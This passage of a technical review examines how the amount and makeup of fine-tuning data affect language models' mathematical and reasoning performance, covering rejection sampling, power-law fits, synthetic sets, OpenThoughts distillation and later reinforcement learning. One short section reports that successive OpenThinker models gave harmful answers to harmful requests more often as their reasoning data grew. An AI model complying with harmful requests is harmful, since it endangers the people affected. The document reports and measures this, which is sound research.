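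LLaMA 7B's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% when it was trained on about five distinct solution paths per problem, all generated by a fine-tuned copy of itself. Yuan and colleagues then pooled solutions from four models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which gave them almost 13 distinct paths per problem and 104,000 training examples. LLaMA 7B reached 49.3% after training on them.

The number of distinct paths mattered more than the number of examples. When the team skipped deduplication (step 4), each model's set had about 400,000 examples instead of 47,000, and three of the four models tested scored lower. LLaMA 33B solved the training problems in 89 of 100 attempts on average, but it had largely memorised the original solutions and produced fewer than three distinct paths per problem. Training on these did not improve its score (54.5%, against 54.6% before). Training on the pooled solutions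 of the smaller models raised it to 56.5%, but the pooled solutions did not help LLaMA 65B.

The first gain, from 35.9% to 41.7%, is hard to describe as new knowledge, because the model was imitating solutions it could already write to problems it had already trained on. The ordinary fine-tuned model also reached 48.7% when the researchers took its most frequent answer over 100 attempts, about the same as the 49.3% that the model trained on the pooled set reached in a single attempt. Greater reliability would explain that single-attempt score. However, with voting, the model trained on the pooled set reached 61.8%, and some of that improvement may come from the larger models in the pool, which were in effect teachers.

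### Power laws across tasks and models

Raghavendra and colleagues extended this kind of experiment to newer models and to tasks other than mathematics. Their aim was to test the superficial alignment hypothesis directly. They used base models, because developers have probably trained instruction-tuned models on similar tasks already, and fine-tuned them on sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset went:

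| Task | Training set | Examples available | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GSM8K | 7,500 | GSM8K |
| Two-step factual questions | SubQA | 2,700 | 100 held-out SubQA questions |
| Programming | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 | HumanEval+ |
| Following instructions | Conifer | 5,000 | IFEval |
| Following instructions | Dolly | 15,000 | IFEval |

A two-step (or multi-hop) question requires the model to find one fact in order to look up another. One SubQA question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model must first identify Shirley Temple and then recall that she was Chief of Protocol.

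Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B on all five sets, and larger Llama models on some of them. They report that accuracy follows a power law in every case:

P = a D^(1/b)

Here a is the predicted score after one example, and a larger b gives a flatter curve. For Llama-3 8B, the fitted b is 7.66 on mathematics and 23.43 on programming, so doubling the data multiplies the mathematics score by 1.095 and the programming score by only 1.03. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (2023) reports a similar contrast for the first LLaMA models. General conversational ability appeared with about a thousand examples and improved slowly after that, while mathematics scores kept rising with more data at every model size. The flat curve in *LIMA* and the rising curves on GSM8K can both be right, since they describe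 different abilities.

### What a fitted curve predicts

For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, the appendix gives a = 19.47 and b = 7.66. With 1,000 examples the formula yields

P = 19.47 × 1000^(1/7.66) ≈ 48.0%

which is close to the 46.5% that Raghavendra and colleagues measured. Doubling the set to 2,000 examples should raise the score to 48.0 × 1.095, or about 52.5%, and the full 7,500 should give about 62%.

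The same formula predicts a perfect score at (100/19.47)^7.66 examples, or roughly 278,000, and impossible scores beyond that. For Llama-3 70B, with a = 32.07 and b = 9.07, it predicts a perfect score at only about 30,000 examples, four times the size of the GSM8K training set. Both curves must level off before these points, but the formula does not show where. The fit is good evidence that these models can keep improving on GSM8K beyond a thousand examples, but not that the gains continue indefinitely.

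The data can't establish the shape of the curve either. A log-linear curve through the fitted scores at 100 and 7,500 examples gives 49.9% at 1,000 examples, while the power law gives 48.0%. A test of 1,319 problems has a standard error of about 1.4 points at this level, so the handful of scores behind each curve can hardly distinguish the two. A curve with a ceiling might fit them as well. The curves diverge clearly only when extended to larger datasets. At 75,000 examples, the power law predicts 84% and the log-linear curve predicts 77%.

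The choice of formula also affects conclusions about model size. Raghavendra and colleagues report that larger models gain more from additional data, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that better models gain less. They disagree even about the same models on the same dataset. On the fitted power laws, going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples adds 1.8 points for Llama-2 7B and 6.4 for Llama-2 70B. In Yuan and colleagues' measurements, the last three doublings added an average of 6.6 points for the 7B model and 1.8 for the 70B model.

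The larger models' greater gains come partly from the mathematics of the power law. Doubling the data multiplies the score by a constant, so a model with a high score gains more points unless its b is much larger. The 70-billion-parameter curves also rest on fewer training runs, which the team limited to save computing power. Llama-2 7B also did far worse in these tests than in the earlier ones. Its fitted curve gives about 21% for the full training set, while Yuan and colleagues measured 41.6% after the same three epochs. Yuan and colleagues always took the most probable token, but Raghavendra and colleagues sampled tokens with some randomness and a repetition penalty, which could hurt in arithmetic because the same numbers keep recurring. The claim that larger models gain more is therefore much less secure than the claim that scores keep rising.

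### Format errors and reasoning errors

A rising score could still come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. To check, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers Llama-3 8B gave before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set, and had GPT-4o classify the errors. The training solutions all had the same layout: a series of sub-questions with their answers, a marker, and the final result. Any departure from this layout was a format error. GPT-4o also looked for mistakes in reasoning and, for mathematics, in calculation, and could assign one answer to several categories.

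Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then changed little, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling up to the full training set. On this evidence, the style claim holds for the first 100 examples but not for the thousands that follow.

When GPT-4o classified the errors, the prompt for reasoning errors told it that the answer was incorrect, which may have encouraged it to find a fault, and the team does not report checking a sample of the labels by hand. The team also reports correlations between the total number of mistakes and each type of error. For mathematics, r² is 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for format errors. This difference means little with only four stages of training, and since most wrong answers in a correct layout contain a reasoning or calculation error, the count of reasoning errors would track the total almost by definition. The drop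 in format errors after 100 examples is more convincing than the correlations, because a language model can easily judge layout.

Fewer reasoning errors also don't have to mean a new ability, since a model can make fewer errors just by becoming more reliable. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compares fully post-trained models with models that received only the superficial part of post-training. It concludes that this part accounts for much of the change in safety and detoxification, but that reasoning tasks also depend on something deeper. Vergara-Browne and colleagues would reply that saturation is not the right test of the hypothesis.

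On GSM8K, GPT-4o had preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers although far fewer of them were correct. Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the comparison on the two-step questions, again with a thousand training examples for each copy. The copy with task-specific training scored 36% and the LIMA copy 21%. This time GPT-4o also favored the task-specific copy, preferring it in 57% of cases and the LIMA copy in 20%. A judge's preference therefore does not always mislead about reasoning, but one cannot know in advance when it will. Some of the LIMA copy's deficit may be due to formatting, since it was not trained on the required answer format.

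### Using new facts

The experiment with 100 news events partly tested whether practice in reasoning helps a model use facts it learns afterwards. For one of the two-step questions, the model has to name the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The event identifies the artist as Miley Cyrus, and the model has to recall who her father is. After training on the events, the base model answered 37% of the two-step questions correctly, while a copy that Raghavendra and colleagues had first fine-tuned on SubQA answered 55% correctly. When they put the relevant event in the prompt instead, the base model scored 34% and the fine-tuned copy scored 71%.

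SubQA contains no news from after the model's cutoff, so it cannot have supplied the missing facts. But part of the advantage seems to come from answering in the right form. Before either copy had trained on the events, SubQA training alone had raised accuracy on simple one-step questions about them from 8% to 32%. The base model must already have been able to answer or guess some of these questions, so they are a less strict test of new knowledge than they first appear.

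In an appendix experiment that avoids most of this difficulty, the team trained both copies on the events as plain text, without questions. The two copies then recalled the facts about equally well, with the base model scoring 35% on one-step questions and the SubQA copy 34%. On two-step questions, the SubQA copy, which had practised two-step reasoning, scored 39% and the base model 16%. This gap of 23 points is too large to be chance, even with only 100 questions. It is the paper's best evidence that the examples improve something more general than knowledge of the training problems, although SubQA training may have drawn out a skill the base model already had.

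### Training and test problems from the same source

One objection to the GSM8K results is contamination, since a model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues retested their fine-tuned copies of Llama-3 8B on GSM1k, a privately held set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, and accuracy again rose with the number of training examples. Leaked test problems therefore cannot explain why accuracy rises with more examples, though they may raise GSM8K scores overall.

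The second objection is that the training and test problems come from the same collection. A model could improve on GSM8K by learning the kinds of questions it tends to contain, without becoming much better at arithmetic reasoning. Testing on GSM1k does not rule this out, because its problems were written to resemble those of GSM8K. A better check is to train on one kind of problem and test on another, as Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) did with LLaMA-2 7B in *MetaMath*.

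The model scored 13.8% on GSM8K after training on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. Expanding that set to 155,000 examples, still using only MATH problems as the source, raised the GSM8K score to 34.6%. Expanding the GSM8K set to 240,000 examples raised the MATH score only from 3.0% to 5.7%. Training on hard problems carried over to easy ones much better than the reverse, so a rising GSM8K score is weak evidence of improvement on harder mathematics.

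### Synthetic sets of up to 14 million examples

GSM8K has too few training problems to show where the gains from adding examples start to shrink. From 2023 on, several teams built larger training sets by having language models write both problems and solutions, and almost all of them found further gains.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to expand GSM8K and MATH to 395,000 examples. They collected additional correct solutions, reworded the problems, and reversed them, giving the answer and asking for one of the original numbers. LLaMA-2 7B trained on this data scored 66.5% on GSM8K, compared with 41.6% when trained on the original set, and 19.8% on MATH. The gains depended on the kind of example added. After the model had been trained on 80,000 examples with additional solutions to GSM8K problems, 20,000 more of the same kind raised its score by only 0.1 points, while 20,000 reversed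 problems raised it by more than 2. Adding the 47,000 examples that Yuan and colleagues had produced by rejection sampling made the results worse.

Ordinary rejection sampling also fills the training set with solutions to easy problems, because a model solves those more often. *DART-Math* (2024) corrects for this by sampling more solutions to hard problems. Across four base models, this beat ordinary rejection sampling on most benchmarks but made little difference on GSM8K, where few problems are hard enough for the imbalance to matter.

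For larger sets, the reports differ on whether the curve flattens:

- *MathScale* (2024) found nearly logarithmic growth for LLaMA-2 7B, up to two million examples, on every dataset in its benchmark.
- *Skywork-Math* (2024), which set out to re-examine the superficial alignment hypothesis, also found that 7-billion-parameter models improve with more synthetic data, but that the gains begin to level off as the set grows.
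- Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMathInstruct-2*, trained Llama-3.1 8B on one, two, five and 14 million examples and saw "no signs of saturation" on MATH, where the model reached 67.8%. Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 51.9%.

The 14 million examples contain only about 600,000 different problems, most of them with many solutions. In a smaller experiment with the total fixed at 256,000 examples, Toshniwal and colleagues found that raising the number of different problems from 1,000 to 6,500 improved accuracy by 10.5 points. The total number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has to learn from, and two curves plotted against it may not be comparable.

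These results don't prove that the additional examples teach new abilities. Yu and colleagues cite the superficial alignment hypothesis and suggest that their set may be a "superior activator" of mathematical knowledge from pretraining. In one experiment that supports this, they trained LLaMA-2 7B on 7,473 GPT-3.5 solutions with wrong final answers. It scored 43.6% on GSM8K, slightly better than with the same number of correct solutions from the original set. Correct GPT-3.5 solutions raised the score to 52.2%, so correctness helped, but the way the solutions were written evidently mattered too. Yu and colleagues point out that a solution with a wrong answer may still contain many sound steps. *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024) similarly combines the two positions, since it fine-tunes on large synthetic sets but its title attributes the ability to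 the models before fine-tuning.

The gains from short solutions also shrink on the hardest problems. After 14 million examples, Llama-3.1 8B solved 91.7% of GSM8K but only 3 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, one more than Meta's instruction-tuned version. Training can thus keep raising accuracy on MATH for millions of examples while barely improving performance on a harder contest. LIMO reached 63.3% on AIME 2024 with 800 examples, but this does not show that the smaller set was better, because LIMO started from a model four times the size, with much more mathematics in its pretraining, and its solutions were long reasoning traces.

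## The same view at larger scale: distilling long reasoning traces into smaller models

The sets of up to 14 million examples contained short solutions, while LIMO and s1 used only about a thousand long reasoning traces. Other developers have combined long traces with large training sets by having a reasoning model write hundreds of thousands or millions of solutions for a smaller model to imitate. These large sets of long traces help a lot on hard contest problems, at least when the smaller model has about seven billion parameters, which suggests that a thousand traces don't bring out everything a model of that size can do.

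### How distillation works

The largest set of controlled experiments on distillation comes from OpenThoughts, an open research project whose earlier set of 114,000 examples Ye and colleagues compared with LIMO. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, describe how the project built its third dataset, OpenThoughts3, which has 1.2 million examples:

1. Choose problems. The team gathered millions of questions in mathematics, programming and science, and kept the ones that seemed hardest.
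2. Remove test problems. They discarded any question that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question or closely matched it character by character. In a trial with 3,092 planted copies, many of them reworded, this method missed 12.
3. Sample the teacher. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote 16 solutions to each question.
4. Filter the solutions, or keep them all. Many projects apply rejection sampling at this point. Guha and colleagues kept everything.
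5. Fine-tune the student. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result for five epochs with the ordinary SFT loss.

Training uses only the teacher's text, not the probabilities the teacher assigned to other possible tokens. Unlike in Yuan and colleagues' rejection-sampling fine-tuning, another model writes the solutions, so they may contain facts and methods that the student could not have produced. A gain from distillation is therefore harder to interpret than a gain from a model's own solutions, because the traces could be eliciting an ability the student already had or teaching it a new one.

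Because 16 solutions share each question, the 1.2 million examples contain at most about 75,000 different questions.

### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

Distillation of long traces became popular in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and several smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, but it trained the smaller models only with SFT, on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning problems, and the rest were ordinary tasks such as writing and factual questions. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and 94.3% on MATH500, and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 55.5% and 92.8%.

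In its R1 report, DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level without a teacher. It applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, more than 25 points below the distilled model of the same size. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better for small models and needs much less computing power, though that saving depends on already having a trained teacher. The comparison does not show how many of the 800,000 examples the student needed, which OpenThoughts set out to investigate.

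### What 1,000 controlled experiments found

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices in the procedure matter, testing one step at a time. For each option, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the student's scores on eight tests: three in mathematics, three in programming and two in science. They adopted one of the best options before moving to the next step. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions until the last step, when the team compared teachers. They held back four more tests, including AIME 2025, until they had settled on a procedure.

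They chose 31,600 examples because that number is midway between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, large enough to give a clear signal and small enough to be practical. With the number of examples fixed, any difference in score has to come from their content.

The team tried 21 sources of mathematics questions. Before fine-tuning, the student averaged about 46% on the mathematics tests. The best two sources raised its average to 58.8% and 58.5%, but fine-tuning on 31,600 long traces for questions from the lowest-ranked source lowered it to 38.6%. A language model wrote the questions in the best source and people wrote those in the second best, and the team found no general advantage for either kind.

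The runner-up was NuminaMath, whose original short solutions had done badly in Ye and colleagues' comparison with LIMO. Guha and colleagues replaced those solutions with new ones written by DeepSeek-R1. The math problems in NuminaMath therefore did not cause the earlier model's poor results.

Combining many sources of questions lowered the scores. Using the best two sources of programming questions gave an overall average of 41.3%, compared with 36.4% for the best 16, and for mathematics Guha and colleagues settled on a single source. They conclude that quality matters more than diversity, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues found that diversity helped in choosing their thousand examples. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Guha and colleagues added sources in order of rank, so each new source was worse than those already in the mix, and the experiment could not isolate the effect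 of diversity from that of quality. One source can also cover many topics, so using fewer sources doesn't necessarily make the data less diverse.

**Difficulty and length.** The best ways to choose questions within a source relied on a language model. For programming, GPT-4o-mini rated each question's difficulty and the team kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, a small OpenAI model answered each question and the team kept those with the longest answers. Compared with random selection, the best filter raised the average by 4% for mathematics and 6% for programming. Both methods are crude. On a separate set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved over 75% of those GPT-4o-mini had rated easiest and more than half of those it had rated hardest. But both methods beat simpler text classifiers, and they support the LIMO and s1 teams' view that hard problems make better examples.

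The team next varied how many solutions the teacher wrote per question, keeping the total at 31,600. With 16 solutions each, the set has fewer than 2,000 questions. In science, the overall averages with one, four and 16 solutions per question all fell between 34.2% and 36.2%, and programming showed a similar pattern. In mathematics, four solutions per question did best and 16 came second. Guha and colleagues chose 16 because it lets a limited supply of good questions produce many more training examples.

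Filtering out bad solutions did not help. For mathematics, the team generated 63,200 solutions and compared methods of selecting half of them. The student averaged 64.8% in mathematics when trained on a random half and 61.4% when trained on a half selected by having a GPT model verify the answers. No method beat random selection by a useful margin in any of the three subjects. A student can evidently learn from traces that reach the wrong answer, as s1 also did. But this may not hold for larger students. On the team's earlier set of 114,000, verification lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1% to 64.5%.

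The same experiment also compared training on all 63,200 solutions with training on a random half, which covered the same questions. At this scale, doubling the number of solutions raised the mathematics average by only 0.8 points, less than the standard error.

**The teacher.** The last step was to replace the teacher, and for mathematics it made a large difference:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score, AIME 2024 | Teacher's own score, AIME 2025 | Student's mathematics average |
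|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 78.3% | 62.7% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0% | 60.0% | 64.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 76.0% | 68.0% | 49.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 scores higher than QwQ-32B on average across all the tests, so Guha and colleagues present QwQ-32B as a weaker teacher that outperformed a stronger one. But DeepSeek-R1's lead comes from science and some of the programming tests. In mathematics the two are about equal, with QwQ-32B slightly ahead. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, is better evidence that a good solver can be a poor teacher. It had the highest AIME 2025 score of the three, yet fine-tuning on its 31,600 traces left the student barely better at mathematics than before.

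This is some evidence against the claim that a small fine-tuning set only activates what the model learned in pretraining. All three runs used the same student, number of examples and source of questions, yet their average scores differed by more than 22 points. Elicitation could still explain the gap if some traces suit the student's existing behavior better than others, which is plausible, but the experiments did not measure this.

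### Shortening the traces

The team also tested whether the student model needs the long, self-checking passages or could learn from a summary instead. They took 12,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 and removed the self-reflective passages, which they identified by phrases such as "but wait". This cut the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 328.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
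|---|---|---|---|
| None (student as released) | 15.0% | 70.8% | 24.6% |
| 12,000 full traces | 34.0% | 84.0% | 45.6% |
| The same traces without self-reflection | 5.0% | 61.8% | 31.5% |

The student trained on the shortened traces did worse in mathematics than it had before fine-tuning. Such a drastic cut may have removed necessary steps along with the checking, and the remaining text may not have been a coherent solution. AIME 2024 accuracy also fell, to 22.0%, when the team left the traces intact but dropped every example longer than 8,192 tokens. This also made the set smaller, so the loss is not due to length alone. Both results still agree with LIMO's demonstration condition.

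### From 316 to 1.2 million examples

Guha and colleagues then tested the effect of set size. They took the best procedure from each stage of their experiments and trained students on 316 to 31,600 examples produced with it. Average scores rose with the size of the set, more clearly in mathematics and programming than in science. Each improvement in the procedure also raised scores across the range of sizes. The choice of question source, question filter and teacher produced the largest gains.

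They saw no reason to stop at 31,600, so they built the full set, with 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. The paper reports scores for the same student at several sizes, though in different experiments:

| Examples from OpenThoughts3 | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 70.8% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
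| 12,000 | 34.0% | 84.0% | 45.6% | 40.7% |
| 100,000 | 54.3% | 89.0% | 51.0% | 43.7% |
| 1,200,000 | 69.0% | 90.0% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems that a computer checks by running the model's code.

The gains from adding data beyond 100,000 examples depended on the test. On AIME 2024, each doubling added about 6.6 points between 12,000 and 100,000 examples and about 4.1 points from there to 1.2 million, so returns were diminishing but still substantial. On MATH500, going from 100,000 to 1.2 million examples added only one point in total, so a researcher who used only that test would have concluded that 100,000 were enough.

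The MATH500 plateau has at least two possible causes besides a limit on what the student can learn. The student had nearly caught up with its teacher, QwQ-32B, which itself scores only 90.6%. Scores also depend on the program used to check the answers. An earlier OpenThoughts model scored 84.4% with one checker and 89.0% with another, because the first did not recognise some correct answers.

On AIME 2024 the student remained nine points behind its teacher. Guha and colleagues leave open whether a student levels off as it approaches its teacher or can overtake it. They report one case of overtaking outside mathematics, on a task of classifying the political direction of US Supreme Court opinions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces reached 82.8%, compared with 73.9% for DeepSeek-R1. The team had used expert labels to discard wrong traces, which would explain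 part of that lead, but a student trained on traces filtered only by majority vote did almost as well.

More examples did not improve the student's score on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, which is a set of expert questions in many subjects. The student scored 12.7% on its multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning and 10.2% after all 1.2 million examples. If these questions depend mainly on specialised facts, the knowledge claim would predict this result, because practice at reasoning does not supply missing facts.

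Two features of the training make the curve harder to interpret than Yuan and colleagues' curve for GSM8K. First, the team did not hold the number of training steps constant. The run on 1.2 million examples had about 12 times as many steps as the run on 100,000, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. Second, between 31,600 and 100,000 examples, they doubled the learning rate and quadrupled the number of examples per step. These settings imply about 1,200 steps on the smaller set and fewer than 1,000 on the larger. Scores on the programming tests dipped slightly between the same two sizes. Guha and colleagues traced the dip on LiveCodeBench to its easiest problems and do not connect it with the settings, but the drop in the number of steps is an obvious possible cause.

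The gains extend beyond Qwen models. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from about 5% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 43.2% to 83.8% on MATH500.

Higher scores did not, however, make the models reliable when a problem's details changed. Guha and colleagues tested distilled models on several versions of very simple word problems that differed in their details but required the same reasoning. OpenThinker-32B, the project's model trained on 114,000 examples, was right almost every time on two versions and wrong almost every time on another. Models trained on the small LIMO and s1.1 datasets fluctuated just as much.

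### Successive releases are not a scaling curve

OpenThoughts released a new model with each dataset, and a table of these models looks like a scaling curve:

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% |
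| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

Almost everything besides dataset size changed between releases, so the scores don't show the effect of size alone. The second release added more questions from the same kinds of sources as the first. The third introduced new sources and included many unverified solutions. The fourth replaced DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, stopped checking answers and used 16 solutions per question. From the third release to the fourth, the set grew by only a fifth and the AIME 2025 score rose by nearly 15 points, so most of that rise must come from the recipe. The recipe also matters for small datasets. A student trained on 12,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 scored 34.0% on AIME 2024, more than twice the score of Bespoke-Stratos-7B, which was trained on 17,000.

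The releases also became less safe. GPT-4o rated the models' responses to a standard set of harmful requests, and gave the highest harmfulness rating to 14.5% of the original student's responses and to 36.8%, 42.8% and 55.5% of those from the three successive OpenThinker models. OpenThinker3's training data contained no examples meant to preserve refusals, which probably contributed. Developers who scale up reasoning data may therefore need to add safety data.

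### OpenThoughts3 against s1.1 and LIMO

Guha and colleagues also compared OpenThoughts3 with the small, selected sets s1.1 and LIMO. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of these small sets, on increasingly large portions of OpenThoughts3, and on two other large sets. They report that OpenThoughts3 did better across data scales on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, programming and most of their other tests.

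This is a fair test of which set a developer should use for a student of this size, and the large set is clearly better. It is a weaker test of the LIMO hypothesis, because Ye and colleagues had found that small models gained much less from their 800 examples. A 7-billion-parameter student that needs a million traces is consistent with that finding. The result does rule out the claim that less is more for reasoning in general.

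Small subsets of OpenThoughts3 compare well with the carefully curated sets. Guha and colleagues selected their questions with simple automatic filters and did not filter the solutions, so elaborate curation may matter less than a good source of hard questions and a suitable teacher model.

OpenThoughts also helps to explain the unexpectedly low scores that Ye and colleagues reported for a model trained on its 114,000 examples. OpenThinker-32B, trained on the same set, averaged 83.7% over AIME 2024, MATH500 and the easier AMC 2023. Even with a perfect score on AMC 2023, Ye and colleagues' model could have averaged only 76.9% across the three. The set is therefore much better than their result suggests, and LIMO's advantage over it came partly from how they trained or tested the comparison model.

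### A thousand, 17,000 and 800,000 examples at 32 billion parameters

For larger students there is no controlled curve of this kind. The closest substitute is a comparison of finished models, all with 32 billion parameters, that Muennighoff and colleagues assembled:

| Model | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
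| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Without Sky-T1, AIME 2024 accuracy rises with the size of the training set, from 50.0% with a thousand examples to 63.3% with 17,000 and 72.6% with 800,000. But the comparison with Sky-T1 shows that little can be concluded from this. Bespoke Labs used the same question sources as Sky-T1, but changed the teacher to DeepSeek-R1 and checked the solutions differently. AIME accuracy rose by 20 points with no increase in the number of examples, which is more than the gain from either increase in set size.

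Comparing only models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces removes the largest confounder. With s1.1 in place of s1, the scores are 56.7%, 63.3% and 72.6%, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of the data in both intervals. This is much less than the 7-billion-parameter student gained from OpenThoughts3. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern for short solutions, where stronger models gained less from each doubling. But the pattern here depends heavily on which of the two figures that *s1* reports for DeepSeek's model is right. If the lower one, 58.3%, is right, the model trained on 800,000 examples did worse than the one trained on 17,000.

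DeepSeek also started from a base model, whereas s1 started from an instruction-tuned one, and a quarter of DeepSeek's examples were not reasoning problems. The question sources, length of training and testing differed too. Muennighoff and colleagues measured s1 themselves but took the other distilled models' scores from their developers' reports. They had s1 choose the most probable token at each step. When Guha and colleagues sampled its answers with some randomness and averaged over repeated attempts, s1 solved only 35.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that two released models may differ at once in their training signals, reasoning style, test-time computation and method of combining answers.

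The comparison does support the conclusion that the same examples can help a large student much more than a small one. After fine-tuning on the 17,000 Bespoke examples, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, while a 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.3%, no better than before fine-tuning. Differences in testing could not account for a gap that large.

For smaller student models, open projects have moved to sets of a million examples or more. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B on 3.9 million examples and then applied reinforcement learning. The model averaged 53.2% over all 12 of Guha and colleagues' tests, while OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3% with a third as many examples and no reinforcement learning. OpenThinker2-32B, trained on its project's set of a million examples, roughly matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, so by then public data could replace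 DeepSeek's unpublished set.

### Whether a larger set still pays before reinforcement learning

Many developers now treat SFT as preparation for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning brings every student to about the same level, a large SFT set is a waste of money, even where it raises the score at first. Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025). They built seven SFT sets of increasing size, the largest with 2.2 million examples in mathematics and programming, and found that larger sets produced higher scores. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to students trained on different sets.

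In their method, the student generates 8 or 16 solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then raises the probability of solutions that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the others. The team began with a limit of 8,000 tokens per solution and raised it in stages to 32,000, while focusing on harder problems. By the third stage they used only about 2,500 problems.

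The cleanest comparison is between two students with the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. One was trained on the fifth of the seven sets and the other on the largest. The student trained on more data scored 6.6 points higher on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning and 1.6 points higher afterwards. With 64 attempts per problem, each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the 1.6-point gap could be due to chance. The gap on programming problems also shrank, from 5.5 points to 1.6, even though the reinforcement learning at this stage used only mathematics.

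This suggests that reinforcement learning makes up for most of the benefit of a larger set. But a second comparison from the same research gives a different answer. Liu and colleagues had earlier applied essentially the same reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which has the same base model and teacher:

| SFT data | AIME 2024 after SFT | AIME 2024 after RL | AIME 2025 after SFT | AIME 2025 after RL |
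|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 800,000 examples | 55.5% | 69.0% | 39.0% | 53.6% |
| Nvidia, 2.2 million examples | 62.0% | 72.6% | 48.4% | 64.8% |

On AIME 2024 the gap between the two narrowed from 6.5 points to 3.6, but on AIME 2025 it widened from 9.4 points to 11.2. The 2025 result is probably more reliable, since that contest's problems are less likely to have been in the models' training data. Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning has a limited ability to close the gap when the starting models differ greatly in quality. The two SFT sets differ in their questions as well as in size, so the lasting advantage may be due to better data rather than more data.

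The details of the reinforcement learning matter about as much as the difference between the SFT sets. In the second stage, changing only how randomly the student sampled its solutions moved the AIME 2024 score between 64.6% and 67.6%. Omitting the first stage, with its 8,000-token limit, lowered the AIME 2025 score at the end of the second stage by almost five points. Liu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1's traces are too long and complex for a small student to reproduce well, and that the tight limit forces it to find a more compact way of reasoning. If so, training on more traces from a very large teacher has a drawback that SFT scores alone do not show.

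Adding reinforcement learning to the student fine-tuned on 2.2 million examples raised its AIME 2025 score by 8.3 points when each model had eight attempts per problem, but by only 1.2 points when each had 128. This indicates that the SFT student could already solve nearly all the same problems occasionally, and that reinforcement learning made it solve them more often. Liu and colleagues point out that lucky guesses on AIME may help the weaker model catch up. On recent LiveCodeBench problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing, an advantage of about 5 points remained at 128 attempts.

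A large enough SFT set can also compete with SFT and reinforcement learning combined. Liu and colleagues report results for OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, another Nvidia model of about the same size, which specialises in mathematics and had only SFT on distilled traces. It scored 74.8% on AIME 2024 and 61.2% on AIME 2025, while their own final model scored 72.6% and 64.8%. Collecting more traces remains a practical alternative for developers with a good teacher model but without the expertise or computing power for reinforcement learning.

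## The view that the dispute is about how much information fine-tuning adds

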